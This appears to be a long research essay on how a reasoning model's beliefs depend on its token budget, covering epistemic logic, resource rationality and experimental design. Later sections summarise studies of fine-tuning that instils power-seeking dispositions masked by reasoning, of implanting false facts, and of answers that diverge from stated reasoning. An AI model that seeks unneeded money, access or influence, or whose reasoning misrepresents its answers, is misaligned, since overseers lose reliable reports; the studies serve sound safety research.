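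On this account, a reasoning model's beliefs depend on what it has worked out, and only indirectly on how many tokens it has used. Once its trace reaches "17 × 59 = 1,003", it is no longer possible for the model that 1,003 is prime, and its credence in that claim should drop to zero. A quick answer can still be irrational. If the model already knew at zero tokens that 17 × 59 = 1,003, and had also inferred that 1,003 is composite, then answering "yes" when asked whether 1,003 is prime was incoherent even by Hacking's standard.

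The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking or calculation, without new empirical evidence. He applied the idea to computer chess. The position on the board already settles whether a move wins, but a program's estimate of its chances reasonably rises and falls as it searches further. The estimates for 1,003 described earlier are also dynamic probabilities. They went from about 15% before any division to 77% after six divisions and zero after the seventh.

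Neither idea specifies which probability a reasoner should start from. Hacking's approach requires Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B, and Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. A model that assigns a credence of 0.99 to 1,003 being prime, without any grounds, might be as coherent in Hacking's sense as one that assigns 0.15.

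### Belief as the output of an algorithm

Halpern and Pucella compare four formal ways of avoiding omniscience, and two of them are especially useful here. The first requires awareness, so an agent knows a claim if it is true in every world she considers possible and she is aware of it. This explains why a person who has never heard of prime numbers has no beliefs about them. It doesn't help with the model, which becomes aware of the claim as soon as it reads the question and so would count as knowing the right answer at once.

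Algorithmic knowledge suits the case better. The agent has an algorithm A that takes a claim and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and

Kφ holds if and only if A(φ) = "Yes".

A natural extension is to add a token budget, so that A_b is the model answering after at most b tokens of reasoning. Then A_0 returns "Yes" to "1,003 is prime" and A_2000 returns "No". Halpern and Pucella mention that in an earlier version of the theory, the algorithm also took the agent's local state as input, which is roughly the relevant information available to her. For a reasoning model, that state would include the trace so far, so two instances with different traces of the same length could believe different things.

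If we read K as knowledge, the definition implies that the model "knows" at zero tokens that 1,003 is prime, although it is not. Halpern and Pucella can exclude this by requiring a sound algorithm, one that returns "Yes" only when the claim is true in every world the agent considers possible. Language models are not sound, so K has to mean something weaker than knowledge, and a forced guess would count just as much as a settled opinion.

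Halpern and Pucella review a proof that, for any finite set of sentences, there is an algorithmic knowledge structure in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. The set could even include incompatible sentences, such as "1,003 is prime" and "17 × 59 = 1,003". The formalism is a convenient notation for beliefs that depend on a computation budget, but it puts almost no limits on which beliefs an agent can hold together.

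### Levels of belief

In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) distinguishes explicit beliefs, which are on an agent's list of things held true, from implicit beliefs, which follow from that list and what all the agents take for granted. For example, if a woman explicitly believes that today is Tuesday, and everyone takes for granted that the museum is closed on Tuesdays, then she implicitly believes that the museum is closed today, even if she hasn't drawn that conclusion.

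This gives one sense in which the model might have believed all along that 1,003 is composite. If its explicit beliefs include the basic rules of arithmetic, it implicitly believed the considered answer, but so did everyone else who knows those rules. A conclusion counts as implicitly believed whether its proof takes one line or a million, so separating implicit from explicit belief still leaves implicit belief logically omniscient.

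Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, analyse a logic with levels of belief between the two. Level 0 contains what the agent's knowledge base states explicitly, plus some very simple consequences. Each further level lets the agent split one more question into cases. She believes α at level k+1 if there is some term t such that, for every value n that t could have, she would believe α at level k after adding "t = n" to the statements she starts from.

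In their example, Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and he is rich. The knowledge base does not state that at least one of the two men is rich, so the agent doesn't believe it at level 0. At level 1, the agent can consider each possible father in turn. If he is Frank, then Frank is rich, and if he is Fred, then Fred is rich. Nobody else can be the father, so the agent believes that at least one of them is rich.

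This is a precise form of budget-relative belief, with case splits as the budget. Chen and colleagues contrast their levels with the cruder method of running an ordinary reasoner and stopping it after a timeout. A token limit is much closer to a timeout, because it limits how much text the model may write, whether that text is a needed inference, a restatement of the question or the same division done twice.

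The definition also requires only that a suitable split exists, so it assumes the agent uses her splits in the best possible way. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which two splits are enough to prove a claim only if the agent starts with the right term. Because the best way to use a limited number of splits can be so hard to find, working out what the agent believes is harder in the worst case than unlimited reasoning when the level is part of the input, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. The problem stays tractable at any fixed level, though.

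For a language model, "what it believes at 2,000 tokens" can mean either what the model could establish within 2,000 tokens or what it actually establishes. A model that happens to try 17 first needs one division to find that 1,003 is composite, whereas a model that tries the primes in order needs seven. Predicting a model's answers requires knowing what it actually establishes.

Levels of belief can't describe a quick answer that the model later withdraws. Chen and colleagues state as a lemma that whatever the agent believes at level k, she also believes at level k+1. Each level is also sound, meaning that she believes only what follows from her knowledge base. If she doesn't start out believing that 1,003 is prime, she won't come to believe it at a shallow level of reasoning. The logic fits a model that answers "I don't know" at zero tokens and "composite" at 2,000. To describe a model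 that answers "prime" first, we need credences that can fall as well as rise.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues provide such credences by treating them as market prices. For each sentence φ there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true, and P_n(φ), the reasoner's credence on day n, is the price at which anyone may buy or sell that share. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. This keeps the idea behind the Dutch book, but only bookies who can find their winning bets efficiently and go on winning forever count against the reasoner, which excludes the bookie who happens to know a factor.

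For any such theorem prover, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, and that much of what we want from a good reasoner follows from the single condition about traders. The credence in each sentence eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying when the price dipped and selling when it recovered. If some efficient method generates a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high credence well before the prover proves them. If there is no efficient way to guess a distant digit of π, the reasoner's credence that the digit is a 7 should be about 10%. In the long run, a logical inductor also expects, at least approximately, that further thought will leave its credences unchanged on average, which is known as the martingale property.

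In this theory, a credence is relative to the amount of computation done. A good reasoner could reasonably have a credence of 0.77 that 1,003 is prime at first and a credence of 0 later, after more computation. Of the theories described so far, this one treats the quick answer most favorably, as a reasonable estimate made with little computation.

The guarantees of logical induction hold only in the long run, so they are much less informative about any particular answer. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how soon the guarantees take effect are poor. A single absurd price gives traders only a limited profit, so on day 5 a logical inductor could have a credence of 0.99 that 1,003 is prime and still meet the logical induction criterion. Their algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Unlike a logical inductor,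 a reasoning model starts again from day 1 with every new conversation.

### Information available under a condition

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo treat the information a person has as relative to the circumstances in which she has to use it. They describe her state of mind with a table, in which each row pairs an elicitation condition with the information available to her under that condition. For example, most English speakers can say at once that "dreamt" is a word ending in "mt", but many get stuck when asked to name an English word with that ending. On Elga and Rayo's account, there need not be a single answer to whether such a person has the information, because she has it for the purpose of answering the question about "dreamt" but not for the purpose of coming up with an example.

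A table for the model might have three rows: one for whether 1,003 is prime, asked with no reasoning allowed; one for the same question with 2,000 tokens of reasoning; and one for whether 17 × 59 is 1,003, again with no reasoning. The first two rows record budget-relative belief. The third shows that the budget is only part of the condition, because the wording of a question can make information available that the model would otherwise need a long trace to reach.

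Someone could fill in such a table after the fact, adding a row for every new answer, but the table would then explain nothing. Elga and Rayo try to prevent this by requiring a person's credences within each row to be coherent, at least with respect to obvious logical consequences. They also apply expected utility to the choice of what to attend to next. A person may be rational to give a poor quick answer but irrational not to think further, depending on what is at stake and how much time and effort further thought would take.

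### When to stop thinking

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) traces the idea that rational agents should take account of how much computation they use to Herbert Simon's 1955 theory of bounded rationality. Simon argued that real agents have limited time, memory and computing power, and that they "satisfice", accepting the first option that meets a standard they have set instead of looking for the best one. In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this into an optimisation problem, which they called resource rationality. A resource-rational agent maximises the expected value of its actions minus the cost of the computation used to choose them.

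Let V(b) be the expected value of a reasoning model's answer after b tokens, and let C(b) be the cost of those tokens. The best budget maximises V(b) − C(b), so the model should keep reasoning as long as the expected gain from more tokens exceeds their cost.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the answer to some yes-or-no question is yes, and it wins a prize if it answers correctly. Further thought will raise its credence to 0.9, with a chance of 0.625, or lower it to 0.1, with a chance of 0.375. Its average credence after thinking is

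0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. It might seem that thinking achieves nothing. But if the model answers now, it says yes and is right 60% of the time. If it thinks first, it says yes when its credence is 0.9 and no when its credence is 0.1, and either way it is right 90% of the time. Thinking is therefore worth up to 0.3 of the prize. For a prize of $10, the model should think if doing so costs less than $3.

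The gain comes entirely from the chance that the model will change its answer. If thinking could only move its credence to 0.7 with probability 1/3 or to 0.55 with probability 2/3, the average would again be 0.6, but the model would say yes in both cases and still be right 60% of the time. It shouldn't spend any computation on that thinking. Good proved the corresponding result for evidence in 1967: for an agent who updates in the standard Bayesian way, free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation, and improves it if there is some chance that the evidence will affect what she does.

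The calculation also assumes that the later credences are accurate, so that answers given with a credence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. A model gains nothing from reasoning that only makes it more confident, however large the increase.

In practice, reasoners rarely know what further reasoning will reveal, and judging it one step at a time can mislead them. Suppose the reasoner who has ruled out every prime factor of 1,003 up to 13 loses 3% of the prize for each further division. Of the 39 numbers between 900 and 1,100 with no prime factor up to 13, 30 are prime, three have 17 as their smallest prime factor, one has 19 and three have 23. Testing 17 raises her chance of being right by 3/39, or 7.7 percentage points, which is worth the 3% cost. If 17 had failed, testing 19 would add only 1/36, or 2.8 points. A reasoner who looked only one step ahead would then stop, even though testing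 both 19 and 23 would add 11.1 points and cost 6% of the prize.

Applying a perfect stopping rule also takes computation, so the agent would have to decide how much computation to use on that too. Simon's fixed standard avoids this regress because the agent doesn't have to calculate the best place to stop. Training could similarly give a model stopping habits that usually work well.

### Two tests of how models spend tokens

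Hu and colleagues tested whether models adapt their reasoning to a task as a resource-rational agent would. Each problem gave the model 3 to 16 variables and a record of trials, and the model had to find the one pair of variables that determined the output through a logical function such as AND or XOR. XOR gives a positive output when exactly one of the two inputs is positive. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16. The researchers generated 3,000 problems from ten functions and gave them to two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, and to two related models that write out their working without special training for reasoning.

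There are two natural strategies. A model can check one pair at a time against all the trials, which requires little memory, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit, which requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs. Another language model, Kimi K2, classified each response and agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases.

The models mostly checked pairs one by one when there were few variables and turned to elimination as the number grew. More trials made elimination slightly less likely. On XOR and its negation, DeepSeek's models moved towards elimination less than on other functions, and Qwen's hardly moved towards it. R1's responses grew longer roughly in line with the number of variables and trials, and were longer on the XOR problems. R1 was almost always right, while DeepSeek V3 fell towards chance or below when it had to answer without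 reasoning first.

Hu and colleagues show that language models adjust their strategy to the problem, though even their best statistical model accounted for only a modest part of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16). They also conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning without any reward for saving computation. This goes further than their evidence, because they did not assign a penalty to token use or calculate how many tokens a rational agent should have used. A longer table also takes more text to work through, even for a model that does not economize on computation, and Hu and colleagues say that longer traces might reflect limits on the models' attention instead of deliberate allocation of computation.

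The XOR result shows why the missing calculation matters. Hu and colleagues explain it by saying that a trial eliminates few pairs under XOR, so elimination isn't worth the memory it takes. But if the model knows the function and the inputs are evenly mixed, an XOR trial rules out about half of the wrong pairs whatever its outcome. An AND trial rules out about three-quarters when the output is positive and a quarter in the more common case when it is negative, which averages about 38%. Elimination might still take more resources under XOR for some other reason, but without a measure of those resources, the theory would have fitted just as well if the models had switched.

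Earlier work found that the length of DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces predicts how long people take on the same problems. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested whether this match depends on the effort setting. They ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort on six sets of problems, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about causes. For each set, they correlated the number of reasoning tokens with human response times.

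The correlations were positive in every case, from 0.24 to 0.91, and hardly changed with effort. Across the six sets, the correlation between average token counts and average human times was about 0.89 at all three settings. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models also wrote more on the kinds of sum that people find harder, such as those with three numbers instead of two.

But the effort setting barely changed how much the models reasoned. On arithmetic, they used almost the same number of tokens on average at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang had said in advance that a constant correlation would be uninformative if the setting did not change the length of the traces, and on arithmetic, at least, it barely did. Their tests of whether effort affected the match were also inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43 from only 12 pairs of observations. They suggest that the setting acts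 as an upper limit and that models learn in training how much to reason about each kind of problem. The explanation about training is plausible, but the upper limit is harder to accept for GPT-OSS, where the effort level is a line of instructions that does not enforce any limit.

What this implies about the stopping rule depends on how the model treats the "low effort" setting. If the model has its answer after 50 tokens, more tokens would bring no gain, and a rational agent would stop there at any setting. If low effort is supposed to signal that each token must bring a larger gain to be worth using, a rational agent should cut back on problems where extra reasoning helps only a little. Hu and Wang's study can't separate these possibilities. Human response times don't measure the optimal amount of reasoning either, since people also spend too long on some problems and too little on others.

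### Whether "rational for its budget" excuses any answer

A critic can object that resource rationality makes it too easy to defend a model. Whatever the model answers and whenever it stops, someone can propose a cost of thinking that makes stopping there the best choice. In the example with the $10 prize, answering at once is rational if thinking costs the model more than $3, and thinking first is rational if it costs less, so either result fits the theory unless someone has measured the cost.

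The objection holds for explanations that let the cost vary freely, and it applies to both of the 2026 studies as tests of whether models use computation optimally. It no longer holds once an investigator sets the cost independently and keeps it constant. Suppose the model faces the same question for a prize of $10 and for a prize of $5, so that thinking is worth $3 with the larger prize and $1.50 with the smaller. If it thinks for the $5 prize but answers at once for the $10 prize, no constant cost can make both choices rational. An investigator could also estimate the cost per token from half of the questions and use it to predict where the model stops on the rest.

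Money may not influence a language model's reasoning, so the reason to limit computation might have to come from its training. If the reward during training counts only correct answers, extra tokens have no drawback for the model except that they use up space in its context. The theory then predicts that the model will keep reasoning until more reasoning cannot improve the answer. If developers subtract a known penalty for each token, the theory can use that penalty, which was not chosen to excuse a particular answer. Hu and colleagues' conclusion looks weaker on this point than they suggest. They present their result as more striking because the models were not rewarded for saving computation, but without some other identified drawback to longer reasoning, there is no trade-off for the models to get right.

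An investigator can constrain the procedure as well. Suppose someone defends the quick "yes" by saying that the model used a simple rule, which calls a number prime unless it is even, ends in 5 or has digits that add up to a multiple of 3. The rule is sensible for a reasoner with little time. Between 900 and 1,100, it calls 54 numbers prime and is right about 30 of them, or 56%. But if the model uses this rule at zero tokens, it should also call 1,001 prime, although it is 7 × 11 × 13, and it should never call 1,011 prime, because its digits add up to 3. If the model gets 1,001 right and 1,011 wrong, the defence fails because the model wasn't using the rule.

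These constraints matter most to interpretationists, who attribute beliefs on the assumption that the believer is rational. If rationality required logical omniscience, they could hardly attribute to anyone the false belief that 1,003 is prime. A standard of rationality that allows for limited computation lets them say that the model believed this when it answered without any reasoning tokens, provided that the same computational limits and procedure also explain its other quick answers. Even then, a rational answer need not express a belief, since a contestant with one second left may do best to guess.

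## Experiments that give the same question different reasoning budgets

Any claim about what a model believes at a particular reasoning budget requires evidence of how its answers vary with the budget, which means running the same question many times at each budget. But every way of controlling how much a model reasons can also change something else.

### Ways of setting the budget

The easiest way to vary the reasoning budget is to use the controls that developers provide, usually an on/off switch or an effort level. The results then apply to the model as people use it, but, as with GPT-OSS, the setting may hardly change how much the model reasons. When Kraishan requested zero reasoning tokens from DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3, they still used 1,188 and 1,074 on average. Kraishan had to take the answers without reasoning from sibling models, so in those two families a difference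 might come from the siblings' different weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did stop reasoning on request, so their comparisons are cleaner.

Another way is a token cap, which stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. A cap is easy to enforce, but a model that reaches it while still reasoning gives no answer at all. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students:

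| Token cap | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses cut off | 100% | 100% | 95% | 67% | 33% | 7% |
| Correct answers | 0% | 0.3% | 9% | 34% | 65% | 79% |

The two rows seem to come from separate sets of runs, which would explain why there are more correct answers than finished responses at 8,000 tokens. Accuracy rises greatly, but up to 32,000 tokens it follows the share of responses that finished. The model mostly went from giving no answer to giving the right one, so these figures are poor evidence that it held a wrong answer and then revised it.

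A cap can also be too short for the answer itself. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, and n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model needs about 12 tokens to write down each move. Eight disks require 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens, not counting any reasoning, so a model capped at 2,000 tokens would fail even if it knew the solution. BeyondBench leaves out problems whose shortest solution would exceed a model's output limit.

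Some experimenters repeat the question when a model runs out of tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, allowed 8,000 tokens per reply and up to three further attempts. Retrying replaces missing answers but discards the longest reasoning traces, so the remaining answers are a biased sample if longer reasoning tends to lead to different answers.

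Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets an answer from every run. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the budget, the experimenter cuts the trace off, adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning, often with a cue such as "the answer is", and lets the model write a short answer. If the model stops too soon, the experimenter deletes the end marker and adds a word such as "Wait", and the model carries on.

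Zavidnyi and colleagues used forced answers to measure how far the reasoning had progressed in the unfinished traces. At 4,000 tokens, forcing raised accuracy by 9 percentage points on the AIME and by 56 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Guessing could account for at most 25 of those 56 points. Many of the unfinished science traces therefore contained enough for a correct answer, while most of the mathematics traces did not.

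Forcing has side effects of its own. A trace that breaks off in the middle of a sentence is unlike most of what the model saw in training, and "Wait" may suggest to the model that it has made a mistake. (Cutting a single trace at several points, to follow one run as it develops, is a different experiment and comes later.)

Lastly, an experimenter can tell the model to think for longer. This works even with models that offer no other control, but an instruction to be more rigorous also encourages the model to doubt its answer, so a changed answer might come from the wording rather than the extra reasoning. The model may also ignore the instruction. Zavidnyi and colleagues report that models not trained on stated token budgets largely ignore it.

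### Reasoning used and the difficulty of the question

Because the requested amount of reasoning is an unreliable guide to how much a model does, Kraishan measured reasoning by the number of tokens each run used. But the model determines that number within its limits, and it tends to use more tokens on hard questions, which it also gets wrong more often.

Suppose that extending a model's reasoning from 500 to 2,000 tokens raises its accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy questions and from 20% to 50% on hard ones. If the model stops at 500 tokens on the easy questions and continues to 2,000 on the hard ones, an observer who sorts its answers by reasoning length will find 90% accuracy for short traces and 50% for long ones. The observer may then conclude that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, even though it raises accuracy on both kinds of question.

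Comparing answers to the same question removes this problem, and Kraishan did so by fitting a separate trend for each question. But one run may still be longer than another because the model had difficulty, which may also have affected its answer. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, whose average use rose only from 1,555 to 1,617 tokens as the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192. Most of the variation in length on a given question must therefore have come from the model, not from the change in the limit.

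Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who don't take their pills. They usually compare patients by assigned dose, because patients who follow instructions differ in other ways from those who don't. Experimenters can likewise compare answers by assigned budget and use the token counts to check whether the budget changed how long the model reasoned. If it didn't, as with GPT-5.1 at budgets above zero, the experiment did not test longer reasoning.

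Training can also limit how much of its budget a model uses. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B further on mathematics with a cap of 4,000 tokens, rewarding only correct answers that it finished within the cap. On the AIME, the retrained model scored 35 percentage points higher than the original with a budget of 4,000 tokens, but 30 points lower with 64,000. With the larger budget, it used about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 for the original. When the researchers made it continue by adding "Wait" up to four times, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME accuracy stayed the same.

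This model probably did about the same amount of reasoning with a budget of 64,000 tokens as it did with 8,000. An observer who saw it give the same answer both times could easily think that the answer had survived eight times as much scrutiny at the larger budget.

### Separating the budget from sampling

Even when the budget has changed the amount of reasoning, two runs may differ by chance. The size of the chance component can be worked out exactly for a question with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose the model answers A with probability p at the short budget and q at the long one. A run at one budget and a run at the other disagree when one gives A and the other gives B, which happens with probability

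D_between = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs at the short budget disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two at the long budget with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is

D_within = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

D_between − D_within = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

This is the disagreement that the budget adds to what sampling would produce anyway. If the model answers A 70% of the time at one budget and 60% at the other, runs at different budgets disagree 46% of the time. That looks like a great deal of mind-changing, but runs at the same budget disagree 45% of the time on average, so the budget accounts for only 0.01. With 90% and 20%, runs at different budgets disagree 74% of the time and runs at the same budget 25%. The excess is 0.49, and nearly all of the change is real. (For more than two answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared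 differences in each answer's probability.)

An experimenter can only estimate p and q, and the squared difference between two noisy estimates is too large on average. If the true probability is 0.6 at both budgets, ten runs at each will give an average squared difference of 0.048, even though the budget has no effect. Calculating the two disagreement rates directly, by comparing each run only with other runs, avoids this bias. Small effects are still hard to detect. An experimenter needs about 350 runs at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.7 and 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level. Ten runs at each budget would usually be enough to detect the difference between 0.9 and 0.2.

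Kaplan used what he calls a null test to measure how much answers differ by chance. Every version of a model answered every question twice, and he compared the two sets of answers, which could differ only by chance. On questions about self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 versions, the number expected when nothing has changed.

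Excess disagreement has to be calculated for each question before averaging. Suppose longer reasoning lowers the probability of answering A from 0.9 to 0.2 on half of the questions and raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 on the other half. The overall share of A answers is 55% at both budgets, so comparing the averages would show no effect, even though the usual answer to every question reversed. If the overall share does change by d, the probabilities for some questions must have changed too, and the excess disagreement averages at least d².

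### Problems with a correct answer

A changed answer is more likely to result from a completed calculation on problems such as whether 1,003 is prime than on other kinds of questions. On these problems, we should expect the right answer to become more common as the reasoning budget grows, and the trace to contain the steps that lead to it.

However, those steps don't always lead to the answer. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to choose chess moves by writing down several candidates, estimating the chance of winning with each, and naming the best. Further training that rewarded only the final move raised the model's accuracy from 21% to 53%, but the share of positions in which it chose the move it had rated highest in its trace fell from 96% to 72%. When the researchers also rewarded correct intermediate claims, accuracy stayed at about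 54% and that share rose to 98%. Kim and colleagues conclude that training on outcomes alone, without first teaching the model a structured way to reason, produces shortcuts that depend on the budget. A correct answer that appears only at a large budget is therefore weak evidence that the model completed the calculation, unless someone has checked that the steps support the answer.

Models can also use external tools to do the calculation. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models on newly generated problems, from sums to Sudoku, so that the models could not rely on answers memorised in training. Without tools, GPT-5-nano's overall accuracy fell by 44% and GPT-5's by 17%. A model that can run a program to factor 1,003 hardly needs to reason about it. If an experimenter compares a quick run without tools to a long run with them, the improvement may come mostly from the tools rather than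 the larger reasoning budget.

Some errors remain even when a model reasons for longer. In the AIME results above, 93% of responses finished within the 64,000-token budget but only 79% were correct, so around one in seven finished with a wrong answer. Repeated runs can help show what kind of error this is. If a model keeps giving the same wrong number, it may have a fixed misconception or a method that always fails at the same step. If the wrong numbers vary, the model is probably guessing, and there is little reason to say it believes any of them.

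### Opinions and preferences

Questions of opinion have no calculation to complete, so if a model's answer changes with its reasoning budget, the change must have another explanation. In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from 2023 to 2025 about 20 topics, including surrogacy, immigration and careers. Each question offered a five-point scale, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and an option to refuse. The models answered each question five times under each of three prompts: one to answer directly, one to reason in writing first, and one to reconsider after being shown their earlier reasoning and answer.

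Kour and colleagues scored agreement between the five repeats from 0 to 1. Reasoning before answering lowered the score for nine of the ten models, usually by a few hundredths. Llama 3.3 70B went from 0.99 to 0.96, and then to 0.93 when it reconsidered. The researchers suggest that different traces lead the model to different answers. Any comparison between budgets therefore needs a measure of chance variation at each budget, since the direct answers alone would understate the variation after reasoning.

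They also measured how strong the opinions were, on an index from 0 for entirely neutral to 1 for always extreme. They describe the effect of reasoning as limited, and the average over the ten models rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. Individual models changed much more. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 0.36 to 0.54 and GPT-4o from 0.45 to 0.64, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The three models with the strongest opinions when answering directly all became milder with reasoning, and the five with the mildest all became stronger. Some of these shifts may not be changes of opinion, because the index counts a refusal as neutral, so a model that refuses less often will seem more opinionated.

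Large reversals were rare. When the models reconsidered, the share of answers that moved by more than half of the scale ranged from almost none for GPT-4o to 8% for Llama 3.2 3B. A move of that size is at least as large as one from "agree" to "strongly disagree". Kour and colleagues found that models that changed their answers had often switched to answering as an AI rather than as a person would. For example, a model asked how important job security is to it in choosing a career might first give a typical human answer and then, on reflection, point out that it has no career. The model has reinterpreted the question, and its view of job security may not have changed.

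The reconsideration prompt is also a poor way to vary the budget. It adds reasoning, but it also shows the model its previous answer and implies that the answer may need changing. If the model then changes its answer, it may be responding to that implied doubt, as a person might when asked "Are you sure?", and not to the extra reasoning.

### Cognitive biases

A model can give different answers at two budgets and be equally biased at both. Kraishan tested this with 30 short management scenarios covering six biases, five scenarios for each. One of the biases is anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Each scenario came in a neutral version and a version with the irrelevant feature, and each of seven models answered each version ten times at each budget. The bias score is

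s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_C and μ_T are the average answers to the neutral and altered versions, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If an anchor moves the average answer from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2.

The biases did not shrink as the models reasoned more, although they should have if reasoning worked like careful thought in people. Across the four model families, the average size of the bias was 0.031 higher in reasoning models than in their counterparts without reasoning (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the best test because its weights stayed the same and its reasoning did grow with the ceiling. The size of its biases hardly changed. Anchoring averaged +0.163 and was positive in all seven models. The framing effect, which depends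 on whether a choice is described as a gain or a loss, was −0.336, the reverse of the human pattern.

Sampling may distort these figures a little. Kraishan measured the size of a bias as the absolute value of the score, so even an unbiased model will usually score above zero, because two averages of ten answers are rarely exactly equal. If reasoning also makes answers more variable, as Kour and colleagues found, it will increase the measured bias without making the model more biased. This could hide a small real improvement. The models also averaged no more than about 3,400 reasoning tokens on any scenario, and Claude only about 800, so the experiment didn't test much longer deliberation.

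Anchoring can make a model's answer stable without making it accurate. Suppose a model estimates 70 at every budget, but 50 at every budget when the prompt leaves out an irrelevant number. Neither estimate is a view it holds independently of the prompt, though an observer who saw only the first set of answers could mistake 70 for a settled belief. Checking an answer at several budgets only protects against mistakes that reasoning tends to correct. Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, and with so few scenarios the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

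### Dispositions after fine-tuning

The most striking effect of reasoning comes from Kaplan's study of dispositions, his term for a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. He gave Qwen3.5-9B further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He then asked it 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, to test whether it would turn down money, access or influence that its task did not require. Another language model classified the replies.

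With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice turned down such offers about 95% of the time, 1.2 percentage points less than the version trained on correct advice alone. With reasoning off, it turned them down about 57% of the time, 30 points less than the other version. By the formula above, switching reasoning on or off added at least 0.14 to the disagreement between runs. The model also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

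Kaplan then used budget forcing to see how much reasoning it took to close the gap between the two versions. The gap was 21 points with no reasoning, 5 points after 256 tokens, 2 points after 1,024 and 4 points after 4,096. The 256-token budget cut off 87% of the traces, so even a few sentences of unfinished reasoning closed most of the gap. The slightly larger gap at 4,096 tokens may reflect how Kaplan treated long traces. In the main experiment he discarded runs that used up their tokens and asked again, but here he cut them off and made the model answer. The cut-off runs showed somewhat more of the effects of the harmful training.

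He also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either rows of dots or one repeated sentence. The gap was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either kind of filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Part of the effect may therefore come from having any text in the space for reasoning, although the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons. In experiments on belief, going from zero tokens to a few hundred may both add reasoning and put the model into a different mode of answering. Comparing two budgets above zero avoids that problem.

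The existence of the gap is more certain than its size. In three experiments without reasoning, Kaplan measured gaps of 30, 21 and 23 points.

Kaplan concludes that the model had the harmful disposition all along and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. This reverses the suggestion that a model believed its considered answer all along, because Kaplan takes the quick answers to show what the model is really like. His main evidence is a measurement of the model's internal activations. On a scale where training on entirely harmful advice counts as 100%, the 75% version had moved 71% of the way in a direction associated with power-seeking. But Kaplan took these readings with reasoning switched off. They match the model's behavior in that condition but don't show whether the same internal state remained once the model had reasoned. Training on correct advice also moved the reading without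 making the model behave worse, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice.

If reasoning were hiding a bad disposition, we might expect self-interested traces followed by acceptable answers. Kaplan found this in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version. He suggests two other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly, or reasoning may let the model's original safety training take effect. Under either explanation, it is misleading to call one of the two patterns the model's true disposition. The model tends to act one way when it answers directly and another way when it reasons. Kaplan's advice to test models in both conditions is sound whichever explanation is right.

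### Implanted false facts

Reasoning can easily cover up what a model learned from harmful advice, so it might also lead a model to abandon a false fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* as part of a study of what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. They examine whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, keeps to it under scrutiny and challenge, and represents it internally in a way that resembles how it represents true statements.

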